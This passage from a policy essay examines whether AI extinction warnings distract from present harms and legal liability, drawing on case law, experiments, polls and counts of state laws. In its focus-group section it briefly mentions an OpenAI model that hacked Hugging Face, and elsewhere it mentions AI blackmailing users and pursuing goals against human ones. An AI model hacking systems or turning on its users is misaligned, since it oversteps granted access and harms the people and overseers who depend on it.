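*Confronting Tech Power* also makes an early argument similar to the deflection argument. It warns that Europe's move from a rights-based to a risk-based framework could favour voluntary frameworks and technical standards led by industry. AI Now's warning applies to risk regulation in general and does not depend on talk of catastrophe, since a company can ask for a "risk-based" approach to credit scoring as easily as to bioweapons.

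### Coverage, enforcement and sufficiency

"AI is already regulated" can mean that the law applies to AI, that somebody enforces it, or that the law is enough to protect people. The joint statement supports the first claim and promises enforcement.

In the loan example, the law applies as soon as the bank refuses the applicant, but enforcement depends on someone noticing that her letter is vague, knowing that this is illegal and acting on it. The law also may not be enough, because the bank has to disclose the true factor, such as "age of automobile", but does not have to explain how or why it counted against her. She could receive a legal letter and still not know whether the model treats people like her fairly.

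Few people who made the "no exemption" claim thought existing law was enough. AI Now called existing law a foundation for new tools. It wanted to require companies to show that their products do no harm, and to ban some uses, such as software that purportedly reads workers' emotions.

*A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, July 2024) identified more than 80 actions that the federal executive could take without Congress. For example, the White House budget office could require federal contractors, who employ about a fifth of American workers, to test hiring software before using it. Klarman and Conner complained that important powers were going unused, and had "little doubt" that using all of them would still not be enough.

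Their list includes planning for national emergencies involving AI, with existing powers to freeze assets or restrict transactions if the technology contributes to a crisis. People worried about a future catastrophe can therefore also call for the use of existing law, while present harms such as biased hiring may require a new statute.

### Gaps in the law

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, Daniel Gilman (2023) doubted that Khan had described a method for regulating AI. He pointed out that Khan's column was headlined as an explanation of how to regulate AI, but she mostly listed dangers and told regulators to be vigilant, which he called "a state of mind". He asked whether an AI application that put him out of work would violate the FTC Act. He also worried that an agency without a clear idea of what counts as a harm would stretch its powers and discourage useful products.

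A newspaper column is a poor place to set out legal tests, and tests already existed for much of what Khan discussed. Gilman himself agreed that using AI to commit fraud is and should be illegal. The CFPB's circular answers his complaint in detail, though only for credit decisions. His question about losing a job is a good one, because many things that people fear from AI today are legal, and a worker replaced by software would have great trouble meeting the FTC Act's test for an unfair practice.

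He is also right about the upstream firms. Khan did not say when a company that makes a general-purpose model would be responsible for a scam email that a customer wrote with it. Responsibility could depend on whether the company knew about the scam, advertised the model for such uses, or left out a safeguard its competitors had. Without a test like these, developers cannot tell what the law requires of them, and agencies may be reluctant to bring cases.

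Even a clear duty is of little use to someone who cannot show how the harm happened. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson believes that ordinary negligence and product-liability law can handle AI products, but in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) he gives an example that complicates this view. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone in Arizona. He says that even a detailed investigation like the one that followed may not settle whether the cause was poor human oversight, bad sensor programming or a deeper flaw in the system.

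*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) attributes much of this difficulty to unequal access to information, which can defeat a negligence claim even when the harm was plainly foreseeable. It considers arrangements that depend less on what the victim can prove. In the United States, a tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool. These arrangements needed legislation, so a similar one for AI would require a new law, not just enforcement of existing law.

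The problem is much smaller when a claim depends on something easy to check. A borrower who was refused credit only has to show the letter she received, and a worker with a disparate-impact claim does not have to prove intent. Reconstructing what happened inside the AI system is mainly a burden for injured people, whose claims fall under negligence or product liability.

Several companies may also share responsibility for the same harm. One trains the model, another builds a hiring product on it, and an employer uses the product to reject applicants. Each can blame the others, as Workday does when it says it is only a vendor. Courts have long divided fault among defendants, but AI makes this harder because customers can change a model after they receive it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that a developer should bear less of the liability when someone downstream has removed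 its safeguards. Product-liability law supports a similar conclusion, since a manufacturer's liability depends on whether the defect existed when the product left its control.

For some claims, the law already names the responsible party. A bank must give a borrower the reasons for its decision, whoever built its model. The CFPB had also tried to hold suppliers responsible, taking the position in August 2022 that digital marketers who use algorithms to choose a lender's customers can themselves be liable under consumer finance law. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that a 2026 Colorado law requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system on the public) according to each one's share. The rule covers suits under the state's discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

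Existing law can also protect companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the law covers a chatbot's answers, because the user's prompt helps to shape them. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet decided the question.

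Courts have decided some related questions. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that a federal court in California let X keep its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court said the company might lose its protection when its AI tools rewrite or improve advertisements, depending on how much the tools contributed to the content. A federal appeals court also refused to protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a child. These decisions suggest that the more a company's system adds to the content, the weaker its protection becomes. That would leave companies whose chatbots write entire answers with weaker protection, but the question was still open in August 2026.

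A Munich court took a similar view in May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had generated about some publishers. It reasoned that the feature combines and rewrites existing material into new statements. The ruling is preliminary, and because it is German, it does not bind American courts.

Khan's slogan is therefore correct in a limited sense. No federal statute exempted AI by name, but one that Congress wrote for websites might exempt some of it. The First Amendment might too, though *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that a judge in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI has declined to rule that its output is protected speech. Neither defence would much help the bank that refused the loan, because the bank made that decision itself and was not hosting someone else's words.

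Agencies also need money and legal power. At an event at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Khan acknowledged that the FTC had failed in court to stop Meta from buying a maker of virtual-reality apps and Microsoft from buying the game developer Activision, and she lamented the cost of antitrust cases. Dickinson quotes the view that existing agencies "lack the legal authority, expertise, and resources" to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively. For example, the FTC lost legal authority when the Supreme Court took away its quickest route to refunds.

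Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can handle some of the enforcement in place of federal regulators. In 2023, the CFPB also tried an inexpensive way to make up for limited staff by asking engineers and data scientists to report discrimination they knew of by their employers' algorithms. An agency needs fewer staff to work out what a model does when the engineer who built it comes forward.

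These gaps make the deflection argument harder to test, because missing evidence, divided responsibility, Section 230 and small budgets would all have kept liability low even if nobody had warned about extinction. So a small number of successful cases against AI companies would not, on its own, show that such warnings had protected them.

### Existing law as a reason to pass no AI law

Opponents of new regulation make the same claim about existing law but draw the opposite conclusion. In September 2025, the week Senator Ted Cruz renewed his call for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, Lyons (2025) argued in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that liability should depend on the harm, whatever tool caused it. An applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Lyons objects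 to Colorado's original AI Act and to New York City's yearly bias audits for hiring tools because he thinks they discourage useful AI and favour large companies that can afford to comply. He prefers Utah's law, under which a company that breaks consumer-protection law cannot use AI as an excuse, and the Massachusetts attorney general's advisory on how existing state law applies to AI.

Klarman and Conner could accept nearly all of Lyons's premises. The disagreement is over whether existing law is enough, and the claim that AI has no exemption from that law does not settle it. A company that wants fewer legal duties can support its case by quoting Khan accurately, without mentioning extinction.

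Dickinson makes the broader case for restraint. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder and then with fear, and that the fear produces hasty statutes, which large companies are well placed to shape to suit themselves. He would let judges adapt general rules case by case. Someone who believes the deflection argument could use his account of how public alarm might lead to a law that incumbents like. But Dickinson's argument covers any fear, including fear of biased algorithms, so he would be just as suspicious of many of the laws AI Now wants.

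His remedy also depends on people bringing cases and proving them, which his own example of the Uber crash makes doubtful. Lyons's position depends on enforcement too. The claim that best fits a badly designed algorithm is disparate impact, which the EEOC stopped pursuing on its own in the same month Lyons wrote. Anyone who opposes AI-specific laws because discrimination law already covers the harm has a strong reason to object to that decision.

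## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Legislators and agencies respond partly to public concern. If warnings about extinction made people care less about biased hiring software or fraud, officials would feel less pressure to act on those harms, and firms might face less liability. The effect of warnings on concern is one of the easier parts of the argument to test, because researchers can show the warnings to some people and not to others, then ask everyone what worries them.

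### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments of this kind with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, the paper's term for harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

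Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In Study 1 they asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in Study 3.

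The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would also lower people's ratings of immediate risks. If the headlines had not changed beliefs about catastrophe, finding no such drop would be very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

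| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

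A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the table shows only one clear effect. In Study 1, people who read about catastrophe became slightly *more* convinced that AI could cause immediate harm.

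The 0.42-point fall in Study 2 is the result most relevant to critics, although it narrowly missed the cutoff for statistical significance. Kayser-Bril's theory, that a much larger future harm makes present ones look small, predicts a fall on exactly this question. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, and its estimate was slightly positive. Study 3 was larger but not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, whereas Study 2 asked them to rate one from each category. The fall in Study 2 was probably due to chance, though a small contrast effect that appears only in some conditions is still possible.

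Study 3 can rule out a large effect but not a very small one. Its unadjusted P-values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point questions, so it could have missed a real drop of up to about 0.2 points. The paper's title therefore claims a little more than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes's more modest claim in a University of Zurich press release, that talk of distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones, is about right.

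Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Oddly, they gave the two about the same score for impact. Some may not have taken the catastrophes literally, or may have given a high score to anything that sounded serious. Either way, the impact question seems an imprecise way to detect whether one harm makes another look small.

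### What the ratings leave out

The experiments are relevant to the second of the critics' four steps, in which talk of future danger takes attention from products already on sale. But that step is about legislators, regulators and journalists, and Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public. Someone can also be very worried about biased hiring software without thinking that a rejected applicant should be able to sue, or that the FTC needs more investigators. The researchers measured some outcomes closer to policy, including willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, support for AI governance, but the paper's main text gives results only for the ratings.

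Participants using a rating scale also don't have to choose between concerns. They can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, while a Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to pick a subject. A question that names bias reminds people of it, so their answers don't show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from hearing the same message for years. The extinction statement was eight months old by February 2024, so many people in the control group had presumably already encountered the idea. If two years of coverage had gradually shifted people's attention, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the shift.

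Later studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 to measure how their views of existential risk changed over the evening. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is closer to the critics' concern because its participants were AI experts. It randomly assigned them to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The aim was to compare how experts react to different arguments for AI safety, so the study did not test whether they then cared less about discrimination.

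### Which warnings make people act

A related question for campaigners is which kinds of warning get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had good reason to hope that extinction messages would do well.

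There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They therefore had to choose between messages, which a rating scale does not require.

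Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Mental health also did badly, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist. Without that message, mental health would have scored in the middle.

The scores are relative, so even someone moved by all 18 messages would still have had to call some of them the weakest. The study also did not test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, since it did not compare responses to a message about jobs with and without such a warning. Its themes did not include hiring bias or consumer fraud, which are central to the legal argument.

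The result makes it less likely that extinction warnings work by capturing public attention, because they barely seem to attract any. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a Californian teenager's suicide, for which his parents blame ChatGPT. They admit that search data are a rough guide to what people care about.

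Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions mostly decide what happens when the public pays little attention to an issue. A critic could still argue, then, that an extinction warning that interests conference audiences but not voters might suit a company better than a warning about harm to children, which prompts parents to contact their representatives. This is speculation, but the message tests don't contradict it.

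Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in the summer of 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script left out the executives and described the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, and both groups then found catastrophe much more plausible.

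The successful narrative began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included incident reports and a "kill switch" but not lawsuits. Focus groups are small, and the participants heard a script written to persuade them, so this is weak evidence about national opinion. It still fits badly with the idea that executives can steer public concern just by predicting disaster.

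### Do people who fear catastrophe want companies to be liable?

Polls have found majority support for holding AI companies liable since the dispute began in 2023. That year, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology. In 2025, The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reported that 79% thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when someone is harmed by following a chatbot's advice. In Illinois, a poll for the Secure AI Project found that 90% opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a WIRED article quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026).

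These numbers are high partly because asking whether companies should be exempt from liability makes the exemption sound like a favour. Support was lower when Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) gave people two positions to choose between and let them say they were unsure. Of 2,000 adults, 59% said people harmed by faulty AI recommendations should be able to hold developers or deployers liable, and 20% wanted Congress to protect the companies. That wording was also slanted against protecting companies, because that option came with the example of an AI helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

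The same survey asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons or blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. Demand Progress published only the totals for each question, so we can't tell whether the people who fear catastrophe are the ones who want liability. The totals show only that at least 22% of the sample held both views. The Argument and the Illinois group didn't report how many respondents held both views either.

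The nearest evidence is a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, conducted in December 2025 and reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, and they favoured safety over innovation more strongly when choosing between hypothetical policies. We might expect the opposite if fear made people content with voluntary tests. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but for AI in the workplace, which includes hiring software, respondents overall had no clear preference. This evidence is indirect because "risk" in the survey could mean anything from losing a job to losing a war, and because regulation differs from liability.

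Americans seem unwilling to accept voluntary review of AI models even when the subject is catastrophe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84% of likely voters agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The 84% figure is probably inflated, because the institute campaigns for such rules and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The preference for required review is more informative because respondents had to choose between two options.

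Many people also share the critics' suspicion of the industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said the rules AI companies propose for themselves are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public.

In one experiment, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had people spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. People are poor judges of how much they have just changed their minds, and many participants will have guessed which answer Wilson wanted.

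### Whether worries compete, and whose attention matters

People who reject the distraction argument often reply that worries about AI go together. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes the remark that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". The best direct evidence comes from Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. It surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, including superintelligence, job losses, scams and discrimination. Every concern correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average, so people who worried about superintelligence tended to worry about biased algorithms too. A single underlying factor explained about half of the variation in the answers.

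Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors. This is compatible with a positive correlation between the two kinds of worry, because distinct worries can rise and fall together, as anxieties about money and health often do. But a correlation doesn't show that increasing one worry increases the other. Some people give high scores to everything, which would by itself produce positive correlations. People who worry about both kinds of risk also have limited time and only one vote with which to act on them.

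Trippenbach and colleagues make a more practical case that concerns about present harms and extinction support each other. They suggest that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But they warn that campaigns built on this anger could achieve no more than age limits and symbolic bans.

The critics' best answer is that they were mostly talking about powerful people. Myers West complained about a Senate hearing and executives. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction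 in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

This answer is fair, but researchers and commentators also made the claim about ordinary people. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews from 2022, experts complained that popular stories about AI distract the public from what the technology can do now. The Zurich experiments are the best available evidence on that version of the claim, and they count against it.

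The liability polls better fit the version of the argument about people with power. Polls in 2023 and 2025 found that large majorities wanted AI companies to be liable, so if legislators neglected the subject in between, it was not because voters had stopped caring. But lobbying could produce the same gap between voters and legislators even if nobody mentioned extinction.

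## Counts of attention in news, funding and legislation

The critics mostly complain about journalists, funders and legislators, whose articles, grants and laws researchers can count. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, the number of articles, grants and laws about those harms should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, after such talk became common in the spring of 2023.

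Late that year, an AI governance researcher checked several of these records and found little sign of displacement. The researcher, whose work was closer to the catastrophe side of the dispute, called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

The evidence from policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order in October addressed present harms, and between June and November members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and most bills never become law. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing international and domestic processes were better suited to present harms. That division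 of labour is sensible if those processes are working, but otherwise it delays action on present harms.

The researcher also modelled Google searches since January 2022 to see whether interest in existential risk went with more or less interest in four other topics, five well-known critics and five organisations. Ten of these 14 showed no clear effect. Greater interest in existential risk went with more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It also went with slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics" and a drop of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright".

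The copyright result comes closest to showing deflection in these data, since people bring copyright claims against AI companies. Yet searches for copyright rose overall by 1.3 standard deviations from the months before the warnings to the months after. The model also assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was unlikely. Searches, like the surveys and Twitter follower counts, measure the public's interest rather than legislators' interest. On Twitter, critics of the industry seemed to gain followers faster once extinction was in the news.

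The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but set no deadline. These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower decline, because foundations often settle grants many months ahead.

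### How often the news mentions extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most useful study of news coverage because it counts existential risk separately. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence and sorted the sentences into about thirty categories. To check the model's work, two of the researchers had first sorted 1,060 sentences by hand, with almost perfect agreement.

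Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect, 7.2% mentioned human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, 13.0% mentioned discrimination or bias, and 13.6% mentioned privacy. About half the articles mentioned a "societal" risk, but that category includes both election misinformation and predictions of lost jobs, so discrimination is the fairer comparison with extinction.

The 7.2% is probably a little high. In the hand-sorted sample, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential statements, but a quarter of the statements it labelled existential were not. The prompt printed in the appendix defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in the wrong definition. The model seems to have used the category's name instead of that definition.

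The published figures pool almost three years, which is a bigger weakness for testing the distraction argument. ChatGPT appeared near the end of the first year, and a burst of extinction coverage in May 2023 would barely show in the total. The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so they may have missed much of what legislators read.

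These counts depend heavily on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses a different scheme, which groups extinction with ordinary malfunctions under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, almost the same share as discrimination and toxicity (20.2%). Using the 20.0% figure to measure attention to catastrophe would greatly overstate that attention.

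Right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity most often, in 36.1% of their articles, and their examples included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of colour. Such coverage counts as attention to bias, but it does little to help an older applicant whom hiring software rejects.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles containing language about danger, which words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" can signal. The share of such articles rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" without naming any. That coverage fits no category, because a reader might take the phrase to mean fraud, unemployment or extinction.

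### What officials discuss

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored how fully each document covered each of 24 risks. Coverage counted as detailed only if the document described specific measures against the risk, usually in at least a paragraph.

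| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |

Weapons and dangerous capabilities both rank above discrimination, as a critic could fairly point out, but the loss of control that many extinction warnings describe ranks last. About 60% of the documents also mention national security, and a government would worry about cyberattacks and weapons even without warnings that AI might end humanity.

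The figures combine enacted and proposed measures and show no trend over time. They also leave out most laws that apply to every business, which are the laws the deflection argument is about. A legislator who thought discrimination law already covered hiring software would have no reason to write an AI document about it, so a low count could reflect either neglect or confidence in existing law.

Studies of what officials said suggest that a different topic, AI's promised benefits, competed with current harms for their attention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, the series in which Altman testified. Ten of the sixteen witnesses came from industry. The study found that promises of enormous benefits, such as curing cancer, made current harms seem worth accepting.

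Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found something similar in reports by 18 state committees on AI. Discrimination and toxicity came up in 61% of the reports, but across sectors the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. If something is drawing their attention away from present harms, the promise of growth seems a more likely cause than the fear of extinction.

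### What the states enacted

Congress has passed little AI legislation, so most US AI laws are state laws. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, lists 99 state AI laws enacted in 2024 and 136 in 2025 up to late November. Sixty-five of the 2025 laws dealt with deepfakes. Only one, California's SB 53, was a general law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, although New York enacted a similar one soon afterwards.

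By that measure, present harms get far more attention than existential risk. But the measure overstates the difference, because 110 of the 136 laws placed no duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Many deepfake laws, for instance, punish the person who makes or spreads the image, so a state can pass dozens of them without making an AI company liable.

The other 26 laws placed duties on companies, covering matters such as health insurers' use of algorithms, companion chatbots and software for setting rents. None was specifically about hiring. Texas passed a general ban on using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but under that law a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent. A tally would count it as a law against discrimination, though the ban would not help a job applicant whose only evidence is unequal results.

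Employment accounted for 9.6% of the 2025 state bills affecting private companies, and frontier or foundation models for 2.9%, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). Yet by MultiState's list, none of the employment bills produced a hiring law that year. This does not fit well with the critics' account, in which present harms go unaddressed because they get no attention. A plainer explanation, given by the Associated Press in Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, is that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills, including ones that would have held developers accountable for bias, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

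Whether existential risk seems to have distracted California's lawmakers in 2024 depends on what one counts. Governor Newsom signed the deepfake bills but vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risk, so a count of signed laws suggests the opposite of distraction. But that count leaves out the hearings, staff time and lobbying that went into SB 1047, which critics say were misdirected. The fight over SB 1047 might also have helped the smaller bills, since a governor who vetoes one prominent AI bill has a reason to sign others, and a count of signed laws can't show whether it did.

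The following year is more informative because the catastrophe bill, SB 53, passed. MultiState lists eight other new California laws on AI that year. One requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, and another makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help deepfake pornography sites. A third, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Houser had worried that talk of superintelligence would give companies that excuse.

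### The count in 2026

New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes a yearly count of new state AI laws. Its *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Fourteen of the 109 regulate companion chatbots or similar products, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Several others limit prices that algorithms adjust by customer or by time. By October, Illinois had become the third state to regulate frontier models, after California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

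Consumer protection grew and laws about catastrophe remained few, but Brennen also describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, which passed the best-known such law in 2024, cut it back heavily. The collapse matters more to the deflection argument than the rise in chatbot laws, because broad discrimination laws would have given many companies new duties towards people their software rejects.

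The most likely causes have little to do with extinction. Besides the governors' worries about industry, states faced federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were too burdensome, but left child safety and data centres to the states. Both then became busy areas of state legislation. Brennen thinks the order may have helped shape what the states passed, though both subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway.

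All these totals depend heavily on definitions. Brennen's centre counted 159 state AI laws in 2025, while MultiState had counted 136 by November. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counted just 27 in the three years from 2023 to 2025, because it included only laws that could affect private developers and deployers. People can therefore cite a credible count to argue either that states are doing a lot to protect the public or that they are doing very little.

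### The missing comparison

Even perfect counts could not establish whether extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, because they don't measure how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so attention to extinction and attention to present harms both rose. Suppose a legislature held 10 hearings on biased or fraudulent AI in 2022 and 20 in 2023, while its hearings on extinction went from none to 10. Without the extinction warnings, it might have held 30 hearings on bias and fraud in 2023, in which case the warnings displaced 10. Or it might have held only 15, in which case the warnings led to 5 more.

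This weakens the evidence against distraction as much as the evidence for it. More grants, searches and chatbot laws show that present harms did not disappear from view, but not that they got as much attention as they would have without existential-risk framing. Swoboda and colleagues ask critics for evidence about causes, and people who deny any distraction need to provide it too.

To get that evidence, researchers would need to compare places that were similar before 2023 but where extinction risk then got different amounts of attention. A very rough comparison is possible with a few states. New York has a frontier AI law, and in June 2026 its Senate also passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination that includes independent audits. Colorado and Virginia have no frontier AI law, yet Colorado weakened its discrimination law and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

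Connecticut looks more like a case of substitution. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the state dropped a broad bill covering developers and deployers and passed a narrower one with rules for frontier developers and chatbots. But the broad bill had already failed twice, and Brennen notes that the frontier part only protects whistleblowers. The four states don't suggest that catastrophe laws replace discrimination laws. But four states are a small sample, and passing a frontier law is a poor measure of how much legislators had heard about extinction.

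A proper study would measure that exposure directly. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a large scale. It searched speeches from 33 parliaments for words related to AI and automation, then classified the 19,411 results and found 5,317 about AI and work. The study did not code existential risk, but the same method could count speeches about extinction, discrimination, fraud and other topics each month. Researchers could then check whether attention to present harms grew less in the parliaments where talk of extinction grew most.

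Researchers would still have to account for the fact that exposure to extinction arguments isn't random. California legislators hear more about extinction because the AI companies and many of their critics are there, which also leads to more AI bills of every kind. It would help to study cases where exposure depended more on chance. For example, among congressional offices that asked for a fellow from the programme that placed Max Katz with Senator Heinrich, researchers could compare those that got one with those that did not. To test the deflection argument, they would need to track what each office did about legal duties, such as its votes on liability bills and enforcement budgets, as well as which risks it talked about.

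## Voluntary commitments and their effect on legal duties

When Sam Altman asked the Senate to license the most powerful AI models, Myers West predicted a checkbox exercise that would leave companies without real liability. At the hearing on 16 May 2023, senators raised liability several times, and one offered lawsuits as an alternative to Altman's plan, according to *Transcript*, a rush record that Hendrix (2023) published on Tech Policy Press the same day.

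### Licences or lawsuits

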